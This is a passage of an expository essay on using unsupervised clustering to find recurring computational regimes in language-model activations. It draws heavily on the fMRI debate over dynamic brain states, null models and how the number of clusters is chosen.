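# Unsupervised discovery of recurring computational regimes in language models

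## What a computational regime is and how clustering looks for one

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text, and it may arrive at the same prediction in different ways. A computational regime is a way of processing that recurs over many inputs, differs from other ways, and affects what the model does next. Researchers look for regimes by recording a model's internal activity over many inputs and running a clustering algorithm, which sorts the recordings by similarity into groups, called clusters, without using labels. Most of the difficulty is in determining whether a cluster is also a regime.

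A language model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with the same word, "Sweden", in three different ways. It may have stored her birthplace during training. It may have stored only a rule of thumb that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden. Or it may have no useful information about Lindgren and effectively guess, producing a country because one fits the sentence.

In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) sorted prompts into recall, heuristics, guesswork and ordinary text with no fact to complete. They then corrupted and restored parts of the model's computation to see which parts mattered. For recall, the most important processing happened in the middle of the network, at the end of the person's name. For guesses, it happened late in the network, at the end of the prompt. A small classifier trained on these measurements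 identified the correct category in 72 to 78% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. The model therefore does seem to process these categories differently. But Saynova and colleagues defined the categories before looking inside the model, whereas in unsupervised discovery the analyst starts with recordings of the model's internal activity and hopes to find categories like recall and guessing in them.

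### What there is to record

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers, each with an attention step that brings in information from earlier tokens and a feed-forward step that transforms the result. Each step adds its output to the token's existing vector, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. A 500-token text in a 30-layer model yields 15,000 activations, each with thousands of numbers in a model of ordinary size. Each activation can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and clustering looks for regions where many points lie close together.

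### The steps of an analysis

Hennig (2015), in *Clustering strategy and method selection*, stresses that cluster analysis requires many decisions and that no one set of choices suits every purpose. He distinguishes "realist" aims, where the clusters should match some real division, from "constructive" aims, where any convenient partition will do. The search for regimes has a realist aim but mostly uses tools borrowed from constructive projects.

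The first step is to choose the unit to cluster, which can be a token, a sentence or a whole response. This choice limits which regimes clustering can find. A regime that lasts for a paragraph is hard to see in single tokens, and averaging over a response hides a switch in mid-sentence. The 2026 LessWrong forum post *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* uses tokens. It runs 50,000 documents through the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and keeps the layer 20 activation for every token but the first, nearly 25 million in all. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (Carson and Reisizadeh, 2025) uses sentences and keeps one final-layer activation after each.

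The next step is to choose what to measure. Activations are the obvious choice, but there are others. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), for example, clusters susceptibilities, which describe how parts of a model respond to small changes in the data. Scale also matters. If one entry of a vector has values around 1,000 and another lies between 0 and 1, the larger entry will almost entirely determine the clusters under any method based on plain distance. The LessWrong author therefore subtracted the mean from every activation and rescaled it to length one, which discards whatever information the length carried.

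Most analysts then reduce the number of dimensions, partly because describing the width and tilt of a single cloud of points in d dimensions takes d(d + 1)/2 numbers. That is about 2.1 million for d = 2,048 but only 820 for d = 40. The standard tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Carson and Reisizadeh keep 40 directions, which hold about half of the variance. Clustering would then miss any regime visible only in the other half. The reduction can also add structure. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) uses an encoder trained to place neighbouring steps of the same problem close together, so some of the persistence found later may come from the encoder.

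The analyst now picks a clustering algorithm and a state count, K, which is the number of clusters, and someone then names the resulting clusters. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) clusters whole prompts without task labels and uses the labels only afterwards, to interpret the clusters. The LessWrong author also tested whether the clusters are coherent. A second language model was given 20 snippets from one cluster and 20 from 20 different clusters, and it told the two sets apart about 97% of the time. That score is high, but it reveals little about a typical member, because the snippets were the 20 nearest to the cluster's centre, out of roughly 161,000 candidates per cluster at the coarsest level.

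### Four models of what a cluster is

K-means, the simplest of the common algorithms, splits points $y_1,\dots,y_n$ into groups $C_1,\dots,C_K$ so as to minimise the total squared distance from each point to the mean $\bar y_k$ of its group:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i\in C_k}\lVert y_i-\bar y_k\rVert^2$$

K-means implicitly assumes that clusters are round and equally wide. Grün (2018), in *Model-based Clustering*, shows that k-means gives the same answer as fitting K equally common Gaussian clusters with the same spherical spread. She says it is plainly wrong to think that such methods assume less than an explicit statistical model does.

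A Gaussian mixture makes the clouds explicit and lets them vary:

$$p(y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\,\mathcal N(y\mid\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

The model assumes that every point comes from one of K bell-shaped clouds, which may differ in size and shape and may overlap. Cloud k contains a share $\eta_k$ of the points and has centre $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$, the matrix that sets its width and tilt.

Neither method knows anything about order. One could shuffle the sentences of a text, keep their activations as they were, and get the same clusters. A hidden Markov model (HMM) brings order in. It posits an unobserved state $q_t$ at each step t, which switches according to a table of probabilities $T$ and determines the distribution of the observation $x_t$:

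$$P(q_t=j\mid q_{t-1}=i)=T_{ij},\qquad x_t\mid q_t=k\;\sim\;\mathcal N(\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

Griffin, Ahrends and colleagues (2024) apply this form to brain scans in *Stacking models of brain dynamics to improve prediction of subject traits*. This form assumes that exactly one state is active at a time and that the next state depends only on the current one.

In an HMM the state determines where the data lie. In a switching linear dynamical system (SLDS) it determines how they move. An unobserved state $q_t$ switches as before, and it selects the linear rule that produces a continuous quantity $u_t$ from its previous value, while the recordings $y_t$ are a noisy linear view of $u_t$:

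$$u_t=A_{q_t}u_{t-1}+b_{q_t}+\varepsilon_t,\qquad y_t=Cu_t+d+\delta_t$$

The terms $\varepsilon_t$ and $\delta_t$ are random noise. The model assumes that the motion is linear within each state and that switches do not depend on the current position. *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (Linderman, Blei and colleagues, 2016) points out that, because of the second assumption, an ordinary SLDS cannot learn that a system changes its behaviour whenever it enters a certain region. The paper's recurrent version can learn this.

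A switching linear dynamical system (SLDS) comes closest to the everyday sense of "regime". *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* makes that sense explicit by assuming that regimes have different dynamics and that they persist, with a probability above 1/K of staying in the same regime at the next step, where K is the number of regimes. This is a weak requirement. With K = 4, a regime that barely meets it lasts about 1.33 steps on average, the same as if each step's regime were drawn uniformly at random. A general definition cannot require persistence, because a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" has only one token in which to recall or guess.

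### Clusters in data that have no groups

All four methods return K clusters for any K the analyst asks for. Suppose the points lie evenly along a line from a to b. There are no groups, no gaps and no dense spots. The variance of the points is (b − a)²/12. K-means does best by cutting the line into K equal pieces and putting a centre in the middle of each, and Rosenblatt and Roychowdhury (2018), in *Uniform distributions on curves and quantization*, prove that the remaining error is then (b − a)²/(12K²). Each piece is a line 1/K as long as the original, so its variance is 1/K² as large. The share of variance that the clusters "explain" is therefore

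$$1-\frac{1}{K^2}$$

which is 75% for two clusters, 93.75% for four and 99% for ten. A paper that reported four regimes accounting for 94% of the variance would sound convincing, and an even line produces that figure.

Getting the same clusters on repeated runs does not show that the data contains separate groups. Hennig gives the example of points spread evenly over a rectangle twice as long as it is wide. K-means with K = 2 cuts the rectangle across the middle almost identically every time, and the assignment is uncertain for only a few points along the cut. Stability is desirable, but here it only reflects the shape of the rectangle.

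Analysts often leave the choice of K to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. In the form that appears in *A clustering tool for nucleotide sequences using Laplacian Eigenmaps* (2016), it is

$$\mathrm{BIC}=-2\ln L+p\ln n$$

where L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, p the number of parameters and n the number of data points. The lowest score wins. If the data really come from a few bell-shaped clouds, BIC finds the right number given enough data. Real data rarely do, and then, as Hennig explains, the chosen K keeps growing with the size of the dataset, because more clouds always approximate an odd shape a little better.

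The K chosen by BIC depends partly on how much data the analyst collected. In 40 dimensions, each extra cloud adds 861 parameters: 820 for the covariance, 40 for the centre and one for the weight. With 40,000 points, an extra cloud lowers the BIC if it raises the average log-likelihood per point by more than about 0.11. With four million points, a gain of 0.0016 is enough.

### Three claims about a set of clusters

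"We found four regimes" can carry three claims, each stronger than the one before.

The weakest claim is that the data fall into separate groups. A good fit cannot establish this, as the even line shows. A better test compares the real data with a null model, meaning artificial data that keep chosen properties of the real data but contain no groups. Hennig (2015), in *Flexible parametric bootstrap for testing homogeneity against clustering*, estimates the null model's parameters from the real data, draws many artificial datasets from it, clusters each one, and checks whether the real clusters score better. The result depends on which properties the null model keeps. If it is a plain bell-shaped cloud, almost any real data will look clustered, because skew or a few outliers can produce a better score without any groups.

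Another claim is that the groups track how the model processes a text rather than what the text is about. I expect this to be false of most clusterings of raw activations, because the coarse clusters in the LessWrong post include adjectives, verbs, place names and biomedical terms, and in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* every cluster reported across tasks holds prompts from a single task.

A task cluster is ambiguous, since arithmetic and name-matching differ both in wording and, presumably, in processing. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* reports that unsupervised methods meant to find what a model knows seem instead to find whatever feature of the activations is most prominent. Topic and word type are usually more prominent than a difference between recalling and guessing. A fair test has to keep the content fixed while the processing changes, or the reverse. *Signatures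 of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) takes a similar approach, comparing a model's activations as it switches to a new category of items with its activations as it stays within one.

Testing the strongest claim, that the groups make a causal difference, requires an intervention. In the LessWrong post, the model originally continued a prompt ending in "import java" with Java's own libraries. Replacing the activation at the last token with one pointing towards the centre of a cluster for the token "org" made the model continue with packages whose names begin with "org". The post shows two such cases and gives no success rate. Even a perfect rate would leave the other claims open, because this cluster represents a word, and swapping one word for another should change what follows. An effect also doesn't prove that the groups are separate, since moving a point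 from one end of the even line to the other might change the output too. For clusters to count as regimes, all three claims must hold for the same clusters.

### Why brain imaging is the precedent

Neuroscientists have faced this problem for over a decade. They use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to follow brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, then cluster the recordings into brain states, which are recurring patterns of activity or connectivity. Their data also has many dimensions and no labels, and their clustering algorithms always return an answer. Vidaurre, Llera and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioural relevance of spontaneous, transient brain network interactions in fMRI*, say it is still controversial whether changes in fMRI connectivity reflect distinct, passing patterns of communication between groups of neurons. When a person is lying at rest, researchers have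 no ground truth to check the states against. *Toward stability of dynamic FC estimates in neuroimaging and electrophysiology* adds that k-means and hidden Markov models can give different results from one run to the next on the same data.

The analogy with brain scanning is limited because a scanner measures brain activity indirectly and records each moment only once. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah notes that recordings of artificial networks have no noise, and that researchers can record the same neurons again, switch them off, or set them to chosen values. With a language model, an analyst can rerun the Lindgren prompt with an invented Swedish name, read every activation exactly, and check whether the cluster changes along with the way the model reaches its answer. The analyst still has to choose K, the number of clusters, and deal with prompts that differ in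 length and topic as well as in the processing they call for.

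## Brain states from sliding-window fMRI and the test against chance

The blood-oxygen signal in fMRI is slow. When neurons in a region become more active, fresh blood flows in over the next few seconds, and the scanner typically images the whole brain only about every two seconds. Laumann, Snyder and Gratton (2024), in *Challenges in the measurement and interpretation of dynamic functional connectivity*, place most of the neural content of this signal below 0.2 cycles per second, whereas cognitive processes take tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

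Two brain regions have high functional connectivity when their signals rise and fall together, which researchers usually measure with a correlation. Static connectivity is the correlation over a whole scan, while time-varying, or dynamic, connectivity is how the correlation changes during the scan.

### From scans to seven states

Much of the field follows a method from Allen and colleagues (2012), in *Tracking Whole-Brain Connectivity Dynamics in the Resting State*. They used scans of 405 young adults who each lay in the scanner for about five minutes with no task.

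Allen and colleagues first used independent component analysis to separate the mixed signals from thousands of small volumes of brain into spatial patterns, each with a single time course. They kept 50 of these patterns as brain networks. They then placed a 44-second window, which covered 22 brain images, at the start of each scan and estimated the correlation between each of the 1,225 pairs of networks within it. They moved the window forward one image at a time and repeated the estimate until they reached the end of the scan. The window had soft edges, so images near either end counted for less.

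Each window was a point in a space of 1,225 dimensions. K-means sorted the windows of all 405 people together into seven clusters, the number beyond which more clusters improved the fit little. The centre of each cluster is a table of correlations, called a "state". Since each window belongs to exactly one state, an analyst can work out how long a person stays in a state and which state tends to come next. Some of the seven states differed from the static pattern. Some became more or less common as the scan went on, and Allen and colleagues thought this change might be related to alertness.

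Sliding the window makes states look persistent. *Abnormal Brain Functional Network Dynamics in Acute CO Poisoning*, a later study with the same 22-picture window, obtained 178 windows from each 400-second scan, which has room for only nine 44-second windows without overlap. Neighbouring windows share 21 of their 22 pictures, so they will usually be assigned to the same cluster, and long stays in one state would appear even in a brain that had no states.

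Pooling windows from different people can also create clusters, because each person has their own static connectivity, which makes their windows resemble each other more than they resemble another person's. *Functional connectivity dynamics slow with descent from wakefulness to sleep* closely followed the method of Allen and colleagues, including the use of seven clusters, but first subtracted each person's average connectivity from that person's windows. The resulting cluster centres differed markedly from the original seven, and the paper attributes this to the subtraction. The differences between the original states therefore probably reflected, in part, differences between people.

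### How much a short window varies by chance

Hindriks, Adhikari and colleagues (2016), in *Can sliding-window correlations reveal dynamic functional connectivity in resting-state fMRI?*, compare a windowed correlation to a reading from a laser speed gun. The readings jump about even when the car holds a constant speed. How much a correlation r jumps about is easiest to calculate on the Fisher z scale, where the size of the error depends almost entirely on the number of independent points, n:

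$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(z)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

With 22 independent points, the standard error is 1/√19, or about 0.23. If two networks have a constant true correlation of 0.3, the measured correlation will fall between −0.14 and 0.64 in 95% of windows.

Even that is optimistic, because a slow signal changes little from one picture to the next. A signal with no frequencies above B holds roughly 2BT independent values in T seconds. If B is 0.2 cycles per second, a 44-second window contains about 18 independent values and the standard error rises to 0.26. Many analysts filter more heavily. *Resting-State fMRI Dynamics and Null Models* (Miller, Abrol and colleagues, 2018) uses a cut-off of 0.08 cycles per second, which leaves about seven values and a standard error of about 0.5. The formula is rough for so few points, but it implies that estimates of the same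 unchanging correlation of 0.3 could fall anywhere from −0.58 to 0.86.

Much of this noise remains when k-means averages thousands of windows into seven centres, because k-means groups the windows by the same values that chance has disturbed. Windows in which chance raised the same correlations tend to fall in the same cluster, so the centre's values for those correlations stay high however many windows are averaged.

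Laumann and colleagues checked the sampling problem by simulation. They generated 1,000 pairs of artificial signals with the frequency content of real fMRI data at each of several fixed correlations, then estimated the correlation from increasingly long stretches. With less than two minutes of data, the range of estimates for a true correlation of 0.1 overlapped the range for 0.7. Distinguishing 0.1 from 0.3 required about 50 minutes of data.

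The error grows further when the analyst measures how much connectivity varies over a scan. A correlation is a second-order statistic because it multiplies two signals together, and the variance of a correlation is a fourth-order statistic. In a second simulation, with random normal numbers, Laumann and colleagues showed that the uncertainty of a statistic grows with its order at any given sample size. They exempt hidden Markov models from this particular argument because those models do not compute a variance over windows.

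Measurements on real people are consistent with this. Reliability is usually measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in a measure that comes from lasting differences between people. Laumann and colleagues report that studies of sliding-window measures generally find values below 0.5, so more than half of the variance comes from something else. That variance could reflect real changes in brain state rather than noise, since brain states are expected to change and a person who was alert on Monday and drowsy on Tuesday would also lower the ICC. But a low ICC is still a serious problem for using the measure to diagnose a patient.

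Laumann and colleagues surveyed 204 articles from 2022 and the first half of 2023, and 81% measured clinical populations. About 79% used some form of sliding window, and 2.4% used hidden Markov models. The median study had eight minutes of data per person. Reliable estimates of one person's static connectivity require roughly 30 to 100 minutes of data or more, even though static connectivity is easier to estimate than changes in connectivity.

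### Building data in which nothing changes

To find out whether a scan varies more than chance allows, an analyst needs a null model. In this literature it is nearly always a stationary process, meaning one whose statistical properties do not depend on when one looks. Most time-series models use the weak form of the definition, which Lurie, Kessler and colleagues (2020), in *Questions and controversies in the study of time-varying functional connectivity*, give in their glossary. For signals $x_t$ from all regions at time t, it requires

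$$\mathbb E[x_t]=\mu,\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(x_t,x_{t+\tau})=\Gamma(\tau)\quad\text{for every }t$$

so the mean is constant and the covariance depends only on the gap τ between two moments. The signals themselves can still move. Laumann and colleagues use the example of a frictionless pendulum, which changes position all the time while its period stays fixed.

Stationarity is a property of the process that generates the data, and a single scan is only one sample from that process. Suppose two regions correlate at 0.8 in one state and at −0.2 in another, and the brain switches between the states at random, spending half its time in each. Over many imagined repeats of the scan, the two states are equally likely at any given second, and the overall correlation is 0.3. The process is therefore stationary even though it has two states. *Interpreting Temporal Fluctuations in Resting-State Functional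 Connectivity MRI* (Liégeois, Laumann and colleagues, 2017) makes the general point that a stationary process can still have brain states.

One common way to build null data is phase randomisation. A Fourier transform splits each region's signal into waves, and every wave has a strength and a phase, which is its position in time. The analyst adds a random phase $\varphi(f)$ at each frequency f, the same one for every region, and transforms back:

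$$\tilde X_j(f)=X_j(f)\,e^{i\varphi(f)}$$

Here $X_j$ is the Fourier transform of region j's signal. The amplitudes do not change, so each region keeps its frequency content. The static correlations between regions j and k, including those at a delay, depend on the product of $X_j$ and the complex conjugate of $X_k$. The added phases cancel in that product, so these correlations are preserved. Adding the phases does remove any particular moment at which the regions became more correlated.

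If each region gets its own random phases, the cancellation fails and the null data contain no correlations. Pairing signals from different scanning sessions also removes the correlations. Hindriks and colleagues point out that both methods appear in the literature and test the wrong hypothesis, that connectivity is static and zero. Rejecting it may show only that two regions are connected. Hindriks and colleagues knew of only one study, by Allen and colleagues, that had used the version that keeps static connectivity.

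In autoregressive randomisation, the analyst fits a linear rule that predicts each picture from the previous one or few, then generates artificial data by running the rule forward with noise resampled from its prediction errors. The artificial data keep the static correlations and the way activity in one region tends to follow activity in another. Liégeois and colleagues show that fitting the rule to two regions at a time, a common practice, gives more false positives than fitting it to all regions together.

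Both procedures assume that the data are stationary, linear and Gaussian. If a real scan fails the test, any of these assumptions may be wrong, so a change in connectivity is only one possible explanation.

### What the tests found

Laumann, Snyder and colleagues (2017), in *On the Stability of BOLD fMRI Correlations*, used a simpler null model. They generated Gaussian noise with the same frequency content and static covariance between regions as real scans, then ran the same sliding-window analysis on the real and artificial data. According to Miller and colleagues, the clusters from the artificial data were nearly indistinguishable from the real ones. Laumann and colleagues conclude that, after accounting for sampling variability, head motion and sleep, a single correlation structure may be enough to describe the resting brain.

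I think the most damaging result in this literature is that k-means would return a very similar set of states even if the brain had none. The clusters alone are therefore not evidence of brain states, although this result doesn't prove that the brain has none.

Liégeois and colleagues applied phase randomisation and the all-regions autoregressive method to data from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of scans. For most participants, they could not reject the stationary null. They then compared how well different models explained the fluctuations in windowed connectivity. An autoregressive model did better than static connectivity, so a table of fixed correlations cannot fully explain the fluctuations. The autoregressive model also did better than a popular model with discrete brain states. In the terms of the previous section, an autoregressive model is a switching linear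 dynamical system with only one state, so it never switches. They take its better performance to suggest that the resting brain, as measured by fMRI, lacks discrete states.

Failing to reject the null is weak evidence that connectivity is static if the test has little power to detect change. Hindriks and colleagues measured this power by simulating ten-minute scans in which the correlation between two regions changed with a characteristic timescale of two minutes. When the correlation varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, a very large variation, a sliding-window test detected the change 69% of the time. At a standard deviation of 0.1, it did so less than 10% of the time, compared with the 5% expected if there were no change. Their results from real scans were consistent with low power. No single session from resting humans or anaesthetised macaques gave evidence of dynamic connectivity,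 but when they averaged their measures over sessions or subjects, most connections turned out to be dynamic.

Miller and colleagues object to the null model itself. They argue that a person at rest is always remembering, planning or drifting off, so a null model that closely imitates resting scans will also imitate the effects of those shifts. They show that noise with a realistic spectrum often contains long stretches that differ visibly in strength, although the process that generates it is stationary. On this view, a test against such noise compares real dynamics with a close copy of those same dynamics.

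Miller and colleagues also criticize the statistic used in the 2017 paper, multivariate kurtosis, which measures how often data take extreme values. They simulated 1,000 subjects under each of several conditions, with 47 networks and 158 time points per subject. In one condition, nothing changed except that between 3 and 15 of the networks each contained a single brief spike like one a head movement might cause. Kurtosis flagged 93% of these subjects as departing from the null. In another condition, the networks were strongly connected in the middle of the scan and weakly connected before and after. Kurtosis flagged only 5.3% of these subjects, about the rate expected by chance.

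That result is decisive against kurtosis, because a scan could contain an obvious change in connectivity and the test would almost always miss it. Miller and colleagues propose comparing the frequency content of the signals at different moments instead. But their replacement gave higher scores to the spiked data in which nothing changed than to the data whose connectivity changed. Neither point affects the look-alike clusters, which do not depend on kurtosis.

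Their objection to the null is harder to accept in full. A resting mind is surely busy, but that doesn't show that 44-second correlations between blood signals reflect what it is busy with, which was the question. If no null that resembles real data is acceptable, it is hard to see what result could count against dynamic connectivity.

### Time-varying connectivity as a description

On 19 November 2024, *Imaging Neuroscience* published the critique by Laumann, Snyder and Gratton and a short letter defending the other side. Vidaurre (2024), in *Dynamic functional connectivity*, argues that the two sides disagree over a question that has no answer. He says that time-varying connectivity is a statistic researchers invented, and that no fact about the brain makes it a true or false description.

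His argument starts from a model that contains both kinds of dynamics:

$$x_t=Ax_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \varepsilon_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma_{q_t})$$

The fixed matrix $A$ carries activity from one moment to the next, as in an autoregressive model. The noise $\varepsilon_t$ has a covariance that switches with an unobserved state $q_t$, as in a hidden Markov model. Suppose an analyst fits only one of these two models to data from this process. The hidden Markov model's covariance estimates will be somewhat wrong because it has no $A$ to explain the carry-over, and the autoregressive model's estimate of $A$ will be somewhat wrong because it has no states. Both sets of estimates still contain information about the data, and some of it is the same.

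Real scans are harder to test because nobody has a realistic model of how the brain generates the signal. An analyst can fit the combined model and test whether the covariance switches, but a positive result shows switching only under the assumptions of this model, and the brain is nothing like it. Vidaurre thinks comparing how well different models fit has the same problem, because the choice of models and score is ultimately subjective. He would instead ask which description is more useful for the question at hand.

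He gives two examples, both of which would have been awkward to do with a single matrix $A$. In one, researchers trained hidden Markov models on brain data from people watching a film, held the states fixed, and then found the most likely sequence of states while people recalled the same story. This revealed differences in timescale between brain areas, and between watching and remembering. In the other, a hidden Markov model described the sleep cycle in finer detail than the standard stages do.

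Vidaurre also answers the complaint that connectivity hardly changes within a person. Laumann and colleagues support that complaint with data from nine people, each scanned on ten days while doing five tasks. Stable differences between people accounted for at least half of the variance in connectivity, while task effects common to everyone accounted for about 5%. Laumann and colleagues reason that a passing thought at rest is unlikely to change connectivity more than a whole task does.

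But the largest effects are not always the most interesting. Vidaurre points out that in genetics, the largest components of variation in a population mostly reflect ancestry, and researchers looking for the causes of a disease routinely treat them as a nuisance. Similarly, a small variation within a session may predict behaviour better than the large differences in static connectivity do, and he cites studies that found this in certain cases.

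I find this argument persuasive about variance but only half persuasive about usefulness. In both of his examples, the states can be compared with something outside the model, either the film's plot or sleep stages that researchers score independently. States from an ordinary resting scan have no such reference, so it is harder to say what they are useful for. Usefulness is the right standard for what Hennig calls a constructive aim. But the claim that a brain or a language model switches between seven ways of working is about the system itself, and a convenient summary does not support it.

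### Which parts evidence can settle

More data per person can settle whether connectivity varies beyond sampling error. The averaged results of Hindriks and colleagues already suggest that it does. *Can fMRI functional connectivity index dynamic neural communication and cognition?* (2025) fitted several models of time-varying connectivity to Human Connectome Project scans taken at rest, during a memory task and during a movement task. It reports that connectivity follows trajectories in a small number of dimensions, and that researchers can measure them reliably. The paper calls this necessary but not sufficient for tracking cognition. The trajectories are also paths through a continuous space, and need not fall into separate groups.

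Recordings that do not rely on blood flow can show whether the changes have a neural source. Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic BOLD functional connectivity in humans and its electrophysiological correlates*, recorded electrical activity at the scalp during fMRI and found that many windowed correlations rose and fell with the strength of particular brain rhythms, even after correction for motion, heartbeat and breathing. In mice, *Cortex-wide neural dynamics predict behavioral states* (2023) measured correlations in neural activity between 92 regions of the cortex. Ten-minute averages were similar across mice, but one-minute segments differed from each other and changed with what the animal was doing. Some of the change in correlations comes from arousal. *On wakefulness fluctuations as a source of BOLD functional connectivity dynamics* found that four clusters of windowed connectivity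 matched wakefulness and the stages of sleep.

We can also test whether time-varying connectivity is useful by comparing it with static connectivity. *Neurocognitive characterization of behaviour and mental illness through time-varying brain network analysis* made this comparison and found that the time-varying measures explained more of the variance in psychiatric symptoms. The comparison is fairest on people left out of the fitting, because a description with more numbers nearly always fits the original sample better.

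The link to thought is still weak, but a better design could test it. Laumann and colleagues cite studies that asked people after a scan what they had been thinking about. In one study, the highest correlation between their answers and static connectivity was 0.28. This came from comparing different people, so it might reflect what they were thinking that day or the sort of people they are. Scanning the same person many times, in different moods, would separate these two explanations.

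Vidaurre is right that no amount of fMRI data can show that a switching model is the only correct description of the signal. Researchers can still test a narrower claim, that the windows fall into separate groups which a stationary process with the same spectrum and static correlations would not produce.

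## How many brain states there are, and whether repeated fits agree

If the resting brain switches between separate states, researchers should be able to count them, but published counts range from three to twelve. Some of this variation is to be expected, because the studies scanned different people and clustered different measurements. But the analysts also used different rules to choose K, the number of clusters, and every one of these rules can produce a number even when the data contain no groups.

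### Rules for choosing K

With the elbow rule, the analyst runs k-means for a range of K, plots the share of variance that the clusters explain, and chooses the K where the curve flattens. Haudry, Dautricourt and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of an 18-month meditation training on dynamic functional connectivity states*, used this rule on data from 124 older adults and obtained four states, which explained 92.3% of the variance. Schilling, Singleton and colleagues (2025), in *Sex-specific differences in brain activity dynamics of youth with a family history*, also chose four, using scans of 1,886 children. They clustered the activity of 86 brain regions in each image instead of correlations within time windows. They tried K from 2 to 14 and added a threshold to the elbow rule, stopping where the gain in explained variance fell below 1%.

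An elbow appears even on the even line from the first section, where K clusters explain a share 1 − 1/K² of the variance. The Kth cluster adds

$$\frac{1}{(K-1)^2}-\frac{1}{K^2}$$

The second cluster adds 75 percentage points of explained variance, the third 14, the fourth 5 and the fifth 2. Most people would see a bend at three or four, and a 1% threshold would give six. Four clusters explain 93.75% of the variance on this line, slightly more than the 92.3% in the meditation trial. Each window in the trial holds 21 correlations, and four clusters would explain far less of the variance if the windows were spread evenly in 21 directions. The 92.3% therefore suggests that the windows vary along only a few directions, but it doesn't show any gaps between groups of windows.

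The four states in the children form two pairs of opposites, with high and low activity in the default mode network (regions that are more active when attention turns inward) and high and low activity in the visual network. Schilling and colleagues chose four partly because four states are easy to interpret. But k-means with K = 4 would divide points spread evenly around a circle into four equal arcs, whose centres would also form two opposite pairs, even though the points have no distinct clusters. The main findings also held with K = 5, which makes them more credible but doesn't establish how many states there are.

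Other rules score each clustering and pick the best. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Abnormal dynamic functional connectivity in Alzheimer's disease*, tried K from two to nine on scans of 26 patients and 26 healthy people, and two scores pointed to three states. One was the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to its own cluster, a, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, b:

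$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The other was the Calinski-Harabasz index, which compares the variance between clusters, B, with the variance within them, W, for n points:

$$\mathrm{CH}=\frac{B/(K-1)}{W/(n-K)}$$

The average silhouette and the Calinski-Harabasz index are both undefined for a single group (K = 1), so neither can show that the data has no groups. For points spaced evenly along a line, the average silhouette peaks at K = 2 with a fairly high score of 0.63 out of 1. The Calinski-Harabasz index for these points is (K + 1)(n − K), which keeps rising as K increases, so an analyst who tried up to nine states would report nine.

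A peak at three therefore rules out a clean line, but a noisy line can produce one. Suppose the line has variance S, and noise with total variance N is spread over so many directions that a few clusters cannot reduce it. For large n, the index is then proportional to

$$\frac{K+1}{S+NK^2}$$

This peaks at three when the noise variance is between about 5% and 9% of the line's variance. Gu and colleagues also chose K using only 767 of their 6,552 windows, which they picked because the overall connection strength in those windows was far from that of the average pattern. If these windows came from both ends of the range, leaving out the middle would have created a gap that isn't in the full data.

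Analysts usually choose the number of states in a hidden Markov model by comparing free energy, a score that balances fit against complexity, where lower is better. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Altered brain dynamics in post-stroke cognitive and motor dysfunction*, tried 2 to 15 states and found the minimum at five. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Aberrant dynamic properties of whole-brain functional connectivity*, arrived at twelve in a study of mild brain injury and noted that an earlier study had found the same number. Both groups also looked at fractional occupancy, the share of a scan that a state takes up. Free energy has the same weakness as the Bayesian information criterion, which is that a larger dataset can justify more states.

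Four of the five states in the stroke study look like points on a continuum of overall activity, which rises from state 4 to 1 to 2 to 5. State 3 doesn't fit on this scale because some areas on the right side of the brain are more active while most others are less active. A model that must use separate states would split a smooth rise and fall in overall activity in much the same way.

Some studies copy K from earlier work. López-Vicente, Agcaoglu and colleagues (2021), in *Developmental Changes in Dynamic Functional Connectivity From Childhood Into Adolescence*, set it to five "to match previous studies". Copying K makes papers easier to compare, but it also means that their agreement on five isn't evidence that there are five states. Torabi, Mitsis and Poline (2024), in *On the variability of dynamic functional connectivity assessment methods*, likewise took twelve from an influential 2017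 paper, while noting that the field has no consensus on the number.

### The twelve-state model

*Brain network dynamics are hierarchically organized in time* (Vidaurre, Smith and Woolrich, 2017) used Human Connectome Project scans of 820 adults, each scanned four times for about 15 minutes each time. It reduced every brain image to 50 numbers, one per brain network, then joined all the scans end to end and fitted a single hidden Markov model with twelve states. The main text gives no reason for choosing twelve. Each state has its own average activity and covariance matrix, which contains the connectivity between networks. Everyone shares the same twelve states, but each person moves through them in their own order.

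This design largely avoids the sampling problem of short windows, because each state draws on about 328,000 pictures on average, compared with 22 in the window that Allen and colleagues used.

The main result is that the twelve states fall into two sets, called metastates, and the brain moves between states in the same set more often than it moves from one set to the other. One set involves sensory and motor regions, and the other involves regions linked to language and higher cognition. The average session contained about 30 switches between the sets. Vidaurre and colleagues drew 1,000 new samples of 820 people from the original group, with repeats allowed, and every sample gave the same two sets. This supports the division into two sets but doesn't test whether twelve is the right number of states.

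The time a person spent in each metastate was also a stable trait. Predictions from a person's other three sessions correlated at about 0.74 with the actual values, and identical twins were more alike than unrelated people. Random noise would not produce these results. But static connectivity is a stable trait too, so states that only distinguish one person from another, as some sliding-window states probably did, would look just as reliable.

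### When the model stops switching

In the extreme case, the model assigns each person to one state for the whole scan. Ahrends, Stevner and colleagues (2022), in *Data and model considerations for estimating time-varying functional connectivity in fMRI*, call this model stasis. They measure it by finding the state in which each person spends the most time and averaging that share over all S people:

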